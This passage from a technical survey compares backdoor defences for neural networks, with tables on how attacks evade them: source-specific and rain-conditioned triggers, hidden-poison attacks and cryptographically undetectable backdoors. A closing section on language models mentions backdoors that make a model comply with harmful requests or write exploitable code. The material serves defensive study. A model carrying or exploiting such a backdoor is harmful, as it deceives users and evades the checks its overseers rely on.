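One of these, which shrinks the image and enlarges it again, lowered attack success by no more than 5.4 percentage points for six of the eight attacks, and by 67.8 and 89.9 points for the other two. Averaging the model's predictions over several noisy copies of the image helped against only one attack. Retraining the model on adversarial examples lowered attack success by at least 83 points for all eight. In these tests, changing the model was much more reliable than lightly altering the input. However, Pang and colleagues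 warn that methods which clean the model can reduce its accuracy considerably.

The resizing result contrasts with the later Lite-BD work, where shrinking and enlarging was the most effective of ten alterations. Lite-BD was tested on different attacks, and its final version uses a network to restore detail. A purifier's average score therefore depends heavily on which attacks the test includes.

Wu and colleagues ran a larger comparison. They tested 16 defences against 12 attacks on four image datasets and four types of network, with between 0.1% and 10% of the training data poisoned. This produced 11,492 evaluations. For each one, they measured clean accuracy, attack success and the share of triggered images that regained their correct label. They also combine the first two into a single score:

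score = [fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1] / 2

A negative fall (that is, a rise) counts as zero. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and one that stops every attack without lowering accuracy scores close to 1. The score puts defences from different families on one scale, but it gives equal weight to a percentage point of clean accuracy and a percentage point of attack success. A defence scores 0.9 if it stops every attack but misclassifies an extra 20% of clean images, and also if it leaves clean accuracy unchanged but lets 20% of attacks through. The first defence would be far worse for a car that almost never encounters a sign with a trigger on it.

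Most defences scored well against the basic patch attack. They did worse on Tiny ImageNet, the largest dataset in the benchmark, and against one of its oldest attacks, which blends a faint pattern over the whole image. Restoring the correct label was also harder when there were more classes. A patch attack on CIFAR-10 is therefore one of the easier tests for a defence.

The amount of poison affected activation clustering and Neural Cleanse differently. On CIFAR-10, attacks usually succeeded more often after activation clustering when a larger share of the images was poisoned, as they did without a defence. Wu and colleagues suggest that the filter misses more poisoned images when there are more of them. Another possible reason is that when 10% of the images are poisoned, they make up about half of the target class, so a test that flags the smaller cluster could delete the clean images instead.

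After Neural Cleanse was applied, attack success first rose as the poisoned share of the training data increased, then fell sharply. The same happened with plain retraining on clean images, which Wu and colleagues examined more closely. In one attack, the backdoored model classified 99% of the clean retraining images correctly when 5% of the training data was poisoned, but 92% when 10% was poisoned. With more errors to correct, retraining changed the model more and removed more of the backdoor. Some of Neural Cleanse's apparent success at high poisoning rates may therefore come from ordinary retraining rather than the reconstructed trigger.

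The poisoning rate therefore matters in any comparison. Doan and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data for all their models, although they found that 1% was enough for a 100% attack success rate. Gao and colleagues poisoned about 1.2% of the data in their example with digits.

The TrojAI programme provides the largest test of model inspection. By early 2022 it had produced more than 10,000 models, according to Pang and colleagues. Contestants don't know which attacks the models contain, so they can't tune a method to them. But the attacks are fixed in advance, so the programme doesn't test how well a method works against an attacker who adapts to it. In the programme's final report, trigger inversion was effective on more than half of the datasets. That is better than Neural Cleanse's result in Qiu and colleagues' test but well short of the perfect score in the original paper.

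### Why trigger inversion gives unstable results

Some of the variation comes from the settings. A user of Neural Cleanse has to choose a learning rate, a batch size, the number of images and search steps, and a starting value for the penalty on mask size. The designers say that most of their settings suited all the models they tested. They attribute several poor results to incorrect configuration, which is plausible for at least some of the failures above. Settings chosen for small networks may not suit one with 152 layers, even if the user runs the published code correctly. This dependence on settings is also a practical weakness, because a user with a suspect model cannot tell whether a clean result means that the model is clean or that the settings are wrong.

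The search can also settle on a universal adversarial perturbation, a pattern that nobody planted. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, attribute many of Neural Cleanse's misses to these patterns.

Unusually small patterns for clean classes can hide a backdoor even when the search finds the trigger. In the traffic-sign example from the Neural Cleanse code, the anomaly index was 3.65. If such patterns doubled the median absolute deviation but left the median unchanged, the index would fall to 1.83 and the model would pass, even though the target class's mask was the same.

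Trigger reverse engineering can also flag a clean model as backdoored. In tests on a large dataset of celebrity faces, *Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder* (2023) reports an anomaly index above the threshold of 2 for a clean model. Raising the threshold would prevent some false alarms but would also leave more backdoors undetected.

Lukas and Kerschbaum propose calibrating the search against a repaired copy of the same model. The defender makes the copy by retraining the model on a small set of trusted images, pushing its internal activations as far as possible from the original's while keeping its predictions on those images correct. The defender then searches for patterns to which the suspect model is more sensitive than the copy. The attacker's trigger should work only on the suspect model, while other patterns tend to work on both and so cancel out.

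This avoids comparing classes with one another, which fails in a two-class model. But if the repair leaves the backdoor in the copy, the trigger will work on both models and cancel out as well. Lukas and Kerschbaum report that their repair worked on every attack they tried and reduced accuracy by at most 2%. It used 1% of the training data for CIFAR-10, or 500 images, and 2.5% for the much larger ImageNet. The attackers in these tests could only poison data. Backdoors were harder to detect and remove when the attacker controlled the model's parameters.

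Lukas and Kerschbaum's findings on model size seem to contradict those of Qiu and colleagues. Lukas and Kerschbaum found that Neural Cleanse usually detected backdoors in larger models but often failed to reconstruct the trigger. In smaller models it often missed the backdoor, but when it found one it reconstructed the trigger well. Qiu and colleagues found that detection got worse as networks got deeper. The datasets may explain the difference. Qiu and colleagues tested deep networks on tasks with 10 and 43 classes, whereas large models are usually trained on large datasets such as ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. With more classes, the outlier test has more masks to compare, and the clean classes' masks tend to be larger. In both studies, the reconstructed trigger got worse in bigger networks, which makes repairs that rely on it less effective.

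### Combining defences

Pang and colleagues found that attacks adapted to a single defence could often evade it, which is a reason to use more than one. In Neural Cleanse, Wang and colleagues suggest combining a filter that rejects suspicious inputs with repair of the model. But they measured the filter and the repair separately, and the larger benchmarks also test each attack against one defence at a time.

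Veldanda and Garg's results allow a rough estimate of how well Neural Cleanse and STRIP might work together. On the sunglasses network, 38.09% of attacks succeeded after Neural Cleanse, and STRIP missed 10.34% of triggered inputs. If the two made their errors independently, about 3.9% of attacks would get past both. Neural Cleanse also lowered clean accuracy by about two points and STRIP rejected 3% of clean inputs, so together they would newly misread or reject up to 5% of clean faces.

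It is probably optimistic to assume that the two defences fail independently. STRIP detects triggers that override everything else in the picture, and a half-repaired model may respond to the trigger too weakly for STRIP to detect but strongly enough for some attacks to work. On other networks, a second defence would add nothing. STRIP missed every Post-it note, so 12.39% of those attacks would still succeed, and both defences failed on the digits whose target depended on the original class.

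Several defences can also fail together because they inspect the same thing. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, ran Neural Cleanse, STRIP, ABS and MNTD on models whose backdoor stayed inactive until the user converted the model to a compact format for phones and small devices. All four found nothing before conversion, and nearly 100% of attacks succeeded afterwards. ABS and MNTD missed the backdoor even in the converted models. Running STRIP on the device would at least test the model in use, whereas more checks before conversion wouldn't have helped.

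Instead of discarding the images STRIP flags, a car could send them to Februus. At the error rates Gao and colleagues measured on German traffic signs, Februus would alter only 1% of clean signs. The loss of clean accuracy would fall from 1.65 percentage points to about 0.02, if the flagged signs were typical. But at the error rate Veldanda and Garg measured for the Post-it note, Februus would repair none of the triggered signs. The purifier DataElixir already works this way, with its own detector. In SemPurify's tests, DataElixir did much less damage to clean German signs than ZIP, which purifies every image, but twice as many attacks succeeded.

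## Which attacks break the assumptions behind each defence?

A second defence adds little if the same attack defeats both. Each of the four main defences relies on one central assumption about how a backdoor behaves. Neural Cleanse assumes that a single small change makes the model assign inputs from every class to the target class. Activation clustering assumes latent separability, meaning that the poisoned and clean examples of a class form distinct groups in the model's activations. STRIP assumes that the model keeps predicting the target class when the defender blends a triggered picture with others. Februus assumes that the trigger sits in a compact, visible region that its heatmap highlights.

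The first three assumptions tend to hold or fail together. A sticker that overrides everything else in the picture works on pictures of every class, produces distinctive activations and still works when the picture is blended with another. If the backdoor also depends on the rest of the picture, all three defences may weaken together.

The table shows how the defences performed against backdoors that break one or more of these assumptions. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

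| Kind of backdoor | Neural Cleanse | Activation clustering | STRIP | Februus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works only on certain original classes | Flagged 6.5% of target classes | 77.5% false positives at 95% detection | 75.4% false alarms at 95% detection | 15.24% of attacks succeeded |
| Needs an ordinary feature, such as rain, as well as the trigger | Missed every model | – | Missed 63% to 100% of triggered inputs | 85% to 99.8% of attacks succeeded |
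| Trigger differs from picture to picture | – | Found 0% and 31% of the poison in two attacks | AUROC from 0.28 to 0.99 | – |
| Slight warping of the picture | Recovered trigger worked on 62% of images | – | AUROC from 0.40 to 0.48 | – |
| Patch, with activations close to those of clean examples | 2.2% of attacks succeeded after repair | Found no poison | Caught 99.9% of triggered inputs | – |
| Faint overlay, with activations close to those of clean examples | 72.4% of attacks succeeded after repair | Found no poison | Caught 7.4% of triggered inputs | – |
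| Weakness that nobody planted | Found 24, against 315 for a broader search | Scores overlapped with those of clean data | Missed less than 20% on only 3 of 20 models | – |

Februus has the most dashes because few researchers have tested it on these attacks, so the dashes don't show that it resists them. BDMAE, which also rebuilds only suspicious patches, did badly against both warping and overlays.

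### Backdoors that work on only some classes

A source-specific backdoor might make a model classify a stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit sign but still classify a warning sign with the same sticker correctly. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a face recogniser that mistakes one crooked system administrator for the chief executive but still recognises everyone else who wears the trigger.

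When every poisoned example for an ordinary backdoor came from a single class of German traffic sign, the trigger still worked on 54.6% of images from all classes. On random pictures that belonged to no class, it worked at least 98.7% of the time. The model had evidently learned to treat the trigger separately from the sign, which is why such a backdoor is easy to find.

A source-specific attacker limits the trigger to images from a chosen class but otherwise loses little effectiveness. In the same experiments, the trigger worked on about 97% of images from that class and only 5% to 12% of images from other classes. Clean accuracy stayed around 96%.

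Tang and colleagues then set each defence to detect 95% of the target classes or triggered inputs and measured how many clean classes or inputs it wrongly flagged. The table also includes SCAn, the detector they designed for this attack.

| Defence | Traffic signs, ordinary backdoor | Traffic signs, source-specific | CIFAR-10, ordinary backdoor | CIFAR-10, source-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 9.4% | 95.3% | 5.36% | 92.5% |
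| Activation clustering | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |
| STRIP | 1.82% | 75.4% | 0% | 21.6% |
| SentiNet | 0.08% | 82.6% | 0% | 85.9% |
| SCAn, on the training set | 0% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn, on incoming inputs | 0.20% | 0.32% | 0.19% | 0.47% |

At its usual threshold of 2, Neural Cleanse flagged 89 of 1,376 target classes (6.5%) and 5.4% of the clean classes, so a flag was almost useless for identifying which class the backdoor targeted.

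Wang and colleagues foresaw this problem in the Neural Cleanse paper and proposed searching each pair of original and target classes separately, using only images from the original class. This worked on the one pair they tried, but a model with 43 classes has 1,806 pairs. YouTube Face, with 1,283 classes, has about 1.64 million, and searching them all would take roughly nine months at the original 14.6 seconds per search. MM-BD doesn't need to search pair by pair because it doesn't use images from the original classes.

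Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP is ineffective against source-specific triggers, which work only on images from particular classes. If a sticker triggers the backdoor only on stop signs, blending the image with random pictures obscures the stop sign, so the sticker has no effect. STRIP does worse as the number of classes grows, because fewer of the random pictures come from the class on which the trigger works. Tang and colleagues made detection easier for STRIP by blending only with images from that class, but it still raised false alarms on 54.2% of clean traffic signs and 11.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

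Februus did better. Doan and colleagues report that it reduced the success rate of a source-specific attack from 97.95% to 15.24%, though that is still far higher than the rate it leaves with an ordinary sticker. It probably works because the sticker still raises the target class's score, even though the model also needs to see the original sign, so the heatmap can find the sticker and Februus can remove it. SentiNet uses the same kind of heatmap but pastes the suspect region onto other images, where a source-specific trigger does nothing. It failed even when Tang and colleagues gave it the exact trigger.

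### How SCAn separates two groups that overlap

Like activation clustering, SCAn (statistical contamination analyser) inspects the training set. Activation clustering examines one class at a time, whereas SCAn also uses the other classes to estimate how much the images of a single class normally vary.

It treats the activations r of an image in the last hidden layer as the sum of two parts:

r = μ + ε

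All images in a class share the identity μ, while the variation ε differs from image to image. For a stop sign, μ would represent what makes it a stop sign, and ε the lighting, angle and distance. SCAn assumes that ε follows the same distribution in every clean class. A poisoned class then has two identities, μ₁ for the clean images and μ₂ for the poisoned ones, with the same variation around each.

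The defender estimates the covariance S of the variation from a small set of clean images. For each class in the suspect dataset, SCAn then assigns the images to two groups at random, estimates the identity of each group and finds the direction that best separates them:

v = S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)

Multiplying by S⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which images vary anyway, such as brightness. SCAn reassigns the images along this direction and repeats the process until the groups stop changing. Like 2-means, this always produces two groups, so SCAn has to check whether two identities fit the class much better than one:

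J = Σ [(r − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μ) − (r − μⱼ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μⱼ)]

Here μ is the single identity fitted to the whole class and μⱼ is the identity of the group the image belongs to. The sum runs over all images in the class. A large J means the images lie much closer to two centres than to one. SCAn compares J across classes using the median absolute deviation, as Neural Cleanse does with mask sizes, but with a much stricter threshold of e², or about 7.39.

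The clean images have to show how ordinary images vary, but the defender doesn't need many. Tang and colleagues used 10% of the dataset in their main tests and found that 0.3% was still enough. SCAn still worked when up to 17% of the clean set was poisoned, which makes it much more tolerant than repair methods that a few poisoned images can ruin.

SCAn's comparison between classes is a weak point, as it is for Neural Cleanse. With a clean set of 1% of the data, SCAn began to miss infected classes when the attacker used eight or more triggers with different targets. On traffic signs, a clean set of 18% was enough to handle 21 infected classes out of 43. SCAn can also check inputs at run time, but it needs about 50 triggered inputs before it becomes reliable, by which time a door lock would have let in many intruders.

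Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) later got less consistent results in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. When they ran SCAn on a source-specific attack of the same type, it found all the poisoned examples on CIFAR-10 but none on German traffic signs. They mislabelled only 0.3% of the traffic-sign data, compared with 2% in the original tests. This probably explains at least part of the difference, because the second identity improves the fit only slightly when so few examples are poisoned.

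TED++ may be the better choice for a buyer without the training data, since it checks inputs at run time and did well against a source-specific backdoor.

### Triggers that need rain or a smile

In *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2023) studied a backdoor that needs both a trigger and an ordinary feature of the scene. A face recogniser might misidentify anyone who wears the trigger while smiling, and a sign classifier might misread a sign with the trigger only when it rains. The feature can appear in any class and has nothing to do with the correct label. On traffic signs, the attack succeeded 99.2% of the time, and the backdoored model's accuracy on clean inputs was 97.9%, compared with 98.2% for a model without the backdoor.

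The trigger was a small white square, normally one of the easiest to detect. Neural Cleanse missed every backdoored model, with average anomaly indices between 1.55 and 1.72. At a false rejection rate of 1%, STRIP missed every triggered traffic sign and more than three quarters of triggered faces.

Februus fared much worse than against the source-specific backdoor. Between 85.4% and 99.8% of attacks still succeeded, depending on the dataset and on whether the attacker controlled training. Ma and colleagues found that the heatmaps for clean and triggered images looked alike, so Februus couldn't locate the region to remove. Rain covers the whole picture and a smile is part of the face, so neither is a separate object that Februus can remove. Februus can cope with a trigger that depends on other content, as in the 15.24% result above, but only if the heatmap still shows the trigger.

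SCAn missed between 62.2% and 90.3% of the poisoned datasets. It assumes that variation such as weather or facial expression is unrelated to the backdoor, but this backdoor depends on that variation. MM-BD missed three of ten backdoored models. In a repeat test on models where the attack succeeded about 90% of the time, it missed all ten.

### Triggers that change from picture to picture

A sample-specific trigger takes a different form in each picture. Like warping, it leaves Neural Cleanse with no single mask and pattern to recover.

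However, the model has to learn something that all the triggered pictures share, or the backdoor wouldn't work on new ones. Qi and colleagues tested two attacks with sample-specific triggers on CIFAR-10, using 150 poisoned images for each. The silhouette scores, which measure how well two groups separate, were 0.39 and 0.44, compared with 0.47 for an ordinary patch. SPECTRE found at least 99.8% of the poisoned images. Plots of the activations also showed distinct groups for a warping attack. Poisoned training images can therefore be clearly detectable even when the trigger looks different in every picture and defeats a search over pixels.

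That trace didn't help activation clustering much. The method detected none of the poison in one of the two attacks and 30.6% in the other. Its second test may be the reason, as in earlier comparisons, since 150 images are only about 3% of the target class.

An attacker can also divide a trigger into parts. In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Ni and colleagues (2022) tested nearly invisible triggers in an image's three colour channels and report that the triggers withstand Neural Cleanse. In one version, the three parts together worked 90.22% of the time on CIFAR-10. They write that one part alone can't activate the backdoor, but a single part still worked about 25% of the time. A defence that removed only one or two parts might leave some of the effect.

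### Poison that looks clean to the model

Attacks that hide the trigger from people often leave it obvious in the model's activations. Qi and colleagues designed two attacks to remove that trace too, one with a patch and one with a faint overlay. Both assume the attacker can only add training data. The table shows the share of mislabelled poisoned images that each filter found on CIFAR-10 for these attacks and for two ordinary attacks with the same number of mislabelled images.

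| Filter | Ordinary patch | Hidden patch | Ordinary overlay | Hidden overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spectral signatures | 98.0% | 10.0% | 53.8% | 13.3% |
| SCAn | 99.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 100% | 0% | 96.4% | 6.9% |
| Silhouette score | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

The results for SPECTRE are the most informative because it had found nearly all the poison in six ordinary attacks, so its failure here must come from the change in the activations. Activation clustering and SCAn had already failed on the ordinary overlay, so their scores of zero on the hidden overlay add little information. After filtering and retraining, the hidden patch still succeeded at least 93.1% of the time and the hidden overlay at least 62.0%.

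Hiding the poison lowered the overlay attack's success rate without a defence from 89.0% to 76.5%. Both attacks became easier to detect when the attacker added many more poisoned images. On German traffic signs, spectral signatures still found 74.4% of the poison from the hidden patch, but also removed a quarter of the clean data. Even on CIFAR-10, a classifier given labels for the poisoned examples could still detect a difference between the groups, so the attacks had made the trace too weak for these filters without erasing it.

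Defences with a different assumption did better on one of the two attacks. At a false rejection rate of 10%, STRIP caught 99.9% of inputs with the hidden patch, and Neural Cleanse's repair reduced the attack's success rate to 2.2%. When the attacker weakened the patch to get past STRIP, one version cut STRIP's detection rate to 35%, but the attack's success rate also fell to 59.7%. Neither defence worked well on the hidden overlay, but both also did badly on the ordinary one, so the problem seems to be the overlay itself. A company that trains its own model could reasonably filter the data and then run STRIP, although an overlay might get past both. Confusion training, by the same team, is another option because it doesn't rely on separate groups.

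### Weaknesses that nobody planted

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, looked for patterns that behave like triggers in models with no known attacker. They downloaded 40 image classifiers, 14 text classifiers and two models that analyse computer code. Their search extends the mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse to cover changes in colour, style and texture. They found 315 weaknesses, with at least one in every model.

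A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one classifier assign 93.82% of 50,000 test images to a single class. The deliberately planted trigger used for comparison covered 4.6%. Adding the word "tomatoes" changed a text classifier's output on 90% of film reviews.

The count of 315 depends on a broad definition. Tao and colleagues require that a person would still give the altered input its original label, but one of their categories replaces half of a picture with part of another object. These attacks worked almost every time on the CIFAR-10 models, and it isn't obvious that the models were wrong. The small patches are more convincing, with an average success rate of 88.31% on the same models.

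Three existing scanners found far fewer, all of them patches. Neural Cleanse found 24, ABS found 53 and the best of the three found 65. At a false rejection rate of 1%, STRIP missed at least 20% of inputs with a natural patch on 17 of 20 models. Natural patches use features that the model also relies on for ordinary images, so blending with other images disrupts them more than it disrupts a planted sticker.

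Silhouette scores didn't separate clean sets of images from sets that also contained triggered ones either. When Tao and colleagues compared the two, many of the clean sets scored higher. No one had trained the model to label triggered images on a different basis from clean ones, so there was no reason to expect the images to form two groups.

Most of these weaknesses seem to come from the training data. Patterns that Tao and colleagues found using three models usually worked more than 70% of the time on other models trained on the same dataset. Retraining one model on images with newly generated patches cut the success rate of natural patches from 94.99% to 26.93% and lowered clean accuracy by two percentage points.

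This makes the results of a model scan harder to interpret. A small patch that controls the label may be a planted trigger or a natural weakness. A user who wants a safe model should repair both, but only a planted trigger is a reason to accuse the supplier. A warp that works nearly every time may be better evidence of tampering than a patch, because natural warps worked only 31.5% of the time on average on the CIFAR-10 models.

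### A backdoor that appears after retraining

Neural Cleanse also assumes that the model it inspects is the one that will be deployed. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) tests a backdoor that stays dormant in a published image model and becomes active when a user adapts the model to a new task, even if the user's data is clean.

In one test, the user adapted the model to classify aerial photographs. The attack then succeeded 94.11% of the time, compared with 25.31% for the best earlier targeted attack of this kind. Accuracy on clean images was 89.00%, about the same as with the other attacks. The attacker has to anticipate the user's task and target class. Jin and colleagues don't claim that the attack carries over to unrelated tasks.

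The medical example shows how the usual attack success rate can exaggerate an attack. The model sorted tissue images into "tumour" and "no tumour", and the attacker's target was "no tumour". The attack success rate was 91.94%, but this included images that really showed no tumour. The trigger changed the model's answer from "tumour" to "no tumour" on 71.81% of the tumour images. The difference between the two measures is largest in tasks with few classes. Neural Cleanse's outlier test couldn't have flagged this model, because it can't flag any model with two classes.

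Jin and colleagues tried seven defences, including Neural Cleanse. Six either failed to remove the backdoor reliably, made the model much less useful, or stopped working after the user retrained the model. CLIP-Inspector was the exception, but it works only on CLIP models. Scanning a model again after adapting it would at least ensure that the model inspected is the model used. STRIP and Februus already run on the final model, though Jin and colleagues didn't test either.

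### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Every failure so far belongs to a particular defence, so a better detector might fix it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that for some backdoors no practical detector can exist. A backdoor is undetectable in their sense if every efficient test D gives almost the same results on clean and backdoored models:

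|Pr[D(clean model) = 1] − Pr[D(backdoored model) = 1]| ≤ a negligible amount

"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A test with unlimited time might still succeed.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two results about hiding backdoors from a defender. In the first, the defender can only query the model. If secure digital signatures exist, as most of modern cryptography already assumes, a dishonest supplier can put a backdoor into any classifier so that no efficient test finds even one input on which it differs from the original. In the second, the defender can see all the weights and the training data. This result covers only simple models whose hidden features are random instead of learned, and it depends on certain mathematical problems being as hard as researchers believe. It doesn't prove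 that a backdoor can be hidden in an ordinary deep network from someone who inspects its weights.

Both results also assume that the attacker supplies the model. An attacker who only contributes photographs has much less control. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors planted through training data don't belong in the same category.

Under the first version, a buyer can't certify a supplier's model as clean by querying it, however many queries they run. Purification could still work, because a purifier changes each input before the model sees it, without having to decide whether the model is backdoored. If the trigger depends on exact pixel values, even a modest change might destroy it.

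### When a trigger is also a feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) reaches a similar conclusion about training data without using cryptography. Suppose a dataset contains many pictures of cats wearing hats, all correctly labelled "cat". A model trained on it may treat a hat as evidence of a cat, so adding a hat to a picture of a dog could change the model's prediction. The hat is a trigger if an attacker planted those pictures, but an ordinary feature if they occurred naturally. The dataset could be identical in both cases, so an algorithm given only the data cannot distinguish them.

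Khaddaj and colleagues support this with examples instead of a formal theorem. They show that hats can work as a trigger, and that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary classifier label it "tennis ball" without any tampering. The argument is strongest for triggers that look natural and come with correct labels, since a stop sign labelled "speed limit" is visibly wrong whatever the data's statistics. They argue more broadly that every detector must assume something about either the clean data or the attack.

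They propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a given feature, such as a sticker, when k of the training examples have that feature. Here the output measures how strongly the model favours the label given in the dataset. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

An effective trigger must be strong at some value of k, because it has no effect on the model's output when k is zero but controls that output by the final value of k. If another feature were stronger, that feature would make a better trigger.

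To estimate these strengths, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small models for each experiment, each on a random subset of CIFAR-10, and approximated each model's output as a sum of contributions from individual training examples. They proved that the poisoned examples are the unique best solution to a search problem if the trigger is stronger than every other feature by a large enough margin and the approximation is accurate enough. The exact search is too slow to run and requires knowing how many examples are poisoned, so the practical version uses a faster, approximate search without this guarantee.

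The defence worked well in all eight settings tested. After filtering and retraining, the models classified 83% to 85% of triggered images correctly, compared with 11% to 76% without a defence. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. In one setting the assumption failed at first. The attack had poisoned 5% of the data, and even half of that was enough for the backdoor to reach full strength. Adding another poisoned example made no difference, so the trigger appeared to have no strength. Training on smaller subsets of the data solved this.

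Input purification can work without detecting that a picture contains a trigger, but it does have to remove the trigger. If the trigger is an ordinary object, such as a hat, a purifier that restores pictures to look natural will probably leave it in. Natural-looking triggers are therefore a problem for purification as well as detection, whereas a cryptographic trigger that depends on exact pixel values is a problem only for detection.

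### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that a defender with only query access to the model can sometimes remove a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. Their proof assumes conditions on the task rather than the model, because the attacker can choose the model but not the true labels.

A simple textbook case shows the idea. Suppose inputs are strings of bits, added position by position without carrying, and the true answer f is linear, so that f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r) for any x and r. To find the answer for a suspicious input x, the defender picks a random string r and computes:

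f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

The defender queries the model on r and x + r, never on x itself. Each query is a completely random string on its own, even if x contains a trigger, so the attacker can't steer either one towards the backdoor. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, both answers are right at least 98% of the time. Repeating this with new random strings and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

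Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend this approach to more general kinds of task. One method removes all backdoors from a model at once if the true labels are close to a function that consists mostly of a few strong wave-like components. Other methods correct the answer for one input at a time and need less computation, but they require the true labels to be close to a linear or polynomial function.

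Traffic sign recognition isn't known to meet any of these conditions. STRIP also combines an input with random ones, but no rule links the label of a blended picture to the labels of the two originals, so the defender can't use the blend's label to work out the input's correct one. Image purifiers try to get around this by restoring a picture that keeps the original's meaning. Only testing can show whether they remove the trigger and keep that meaning, and the results so far depend heavily on the trigger and the dataset.

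## Do these defences carry over to language models?

An image is still an image after its pixel values change slightly. Neural Cleanse relies on this when it adjusts a candidate trigger in small steps, as does STRIP when it blends two inputs. Text can't be changed slightly because a language model reads it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Gradients show how to change those numbers, but the changed numbers usually don't match any token's embedding.

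A model that writes text also has no short list of classes to search. A traffic-sign classifier has 43 possible answers, but a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10³¹ seven-token answers. The attacker may not want a particular text. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, slant the sentiment of its answers or write exploitable code, and the wording of the output can differ every time.

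### Replacing words instead of blending pictures

*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) extended STRIP to text and sound. The text version makes 100 copies of an input and replaces a random 70% of the words in each with the most distinctive words of a held-out text. The remaining steps are the same as for pictures.

The table shows the share of triggered texts that STRIP missed. By current standards, the classifiers had very few parameters (the numbers a network learns in training).

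| Task and network | Parameters | Missed at 5% false rejection | At 3% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, recurrent network | 2.8 million | 0.65% | 2.05% | 7.10% |
| Consumer complaints, recurrent network | 4.1 million | 1.30% | 3.50% | 19.6% |
| Consumer complaints, convolutional network | 4.0 million | 0.05% | 0.15% | 6.10% |

The average miss rate in the abstract is 1.1% at 3% false rejection, which matches the average of two of the three results. The average of all three is 1.9%. On the four image classifiers that the same team trained, STRIP missed nothing even at 1% false rejection.

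Text is harder for STRIP partly because a replaced word disappears completely, whereas a blended sticker only fades. The film-review trigger had seven words. When 70% of a copy's words are replaced, about two of the seven survive on average, and none survive in roughly 8% of copies. A one-word trigger would survive in only 30% of copies, so these tests probably favoured STRIP. The film-review result also depended on taking replacement words from reviews of the opposite class. Without this step, STRIP missed 10.3% of triggered inputs at a 3% false rejection rate.

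*MetaBackdoor* (2026) applies STRIP to models that generate text, using the entropy of the first generated token. The trigger was the length of the input, so it didn't depend on any particular word surviving STRIP's changes to the text. STRIP exposed the backdoor only when the altered copies of the input reliably crossed the length threshold. For shorter inputs, the entropy was close to a clean model's. First-token entropy would also be a poor way to detect a backdoor that inserts security holes, because insecure code can begin exactly like secure code.

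Chain-of-Scrutiny, a 2025 defence described in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), checks whether a model's reasoning conflicts with its answer, and needs neither the model's parameters nor its training data. It should work better on questions with a definite answer than on open-ended writing, where there may be no clear conflict to find.

### Deleting words that don't fit

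Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, purify text by deleting suspicious words. ONION uses a separate language model, GPT-2, to measure a sentence's perplexity, which is high when the model finds the text improbable. It then removes each word in turn and measures the perplexity again:

suspicion of word i = perplexity of the sentence − perplexity without word i

Removing "cf" from "I really love cf this 3D movie" makes the sentence much more probable, so ONION gives "cf" a high suspicion score. It deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the rest to the classifier. The defender sets the threshold as low as possible without losing accuracy on clean, labelled examples.

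On average across five attacks and two kinds of classifier, ONION lowered attack success by 56 percentage points and clean accuracy by about one. When the trigger was a rare word, the success rate of attacks on BERT, a text classifier with about 110 million parameters, fell from 100% to 38% on film reviews. Every attack succeeded when ONION missed the trigger word, and 18% succeeded even when it deleted the word. Some of that 18% were probably ordinary mistakes, since the model also misclassified about 9% of clean reviews.

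ONION was much weaker when the trigger was a whole inserted sentence, and about 76% of attacks on the same classifier still succeeded. The words in a fluent sentence fit together, so deleting any one of them may not make the text more probable. Februus has a similar weakness with images, where it can cut out a sticker but not a faint overlay.

ONION also deletes at least one word from 29% of clean reviews. Accuracy was 90.3% on reviews that lost no words, 83.3% on those that lost one and 80.4% on those that lost two. Qi and colleagues conclude that the number of deleted words doesn't seem to affect accuracy. The deletions may indeed not have caused the lower accuracy, because reviews with unusual words could be harder to classify anyway.

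Program code is a harder case. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* reports a test in which ONION used a language model trained on code and was given the number of trigger tokens to look for. When the trigger was a fixed piece of unused code, 41.6% of the tokens ranked most suspicious belonged to it, compared with 13.2% when the trigger was a set of renamed variables that differed between programs. Deleting tokens can also stop a program from working, so a wrong deletion does more harm than in a film review. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) reports low detection for models that turn one text into another, because the trigger kept the sentence's structure intact.

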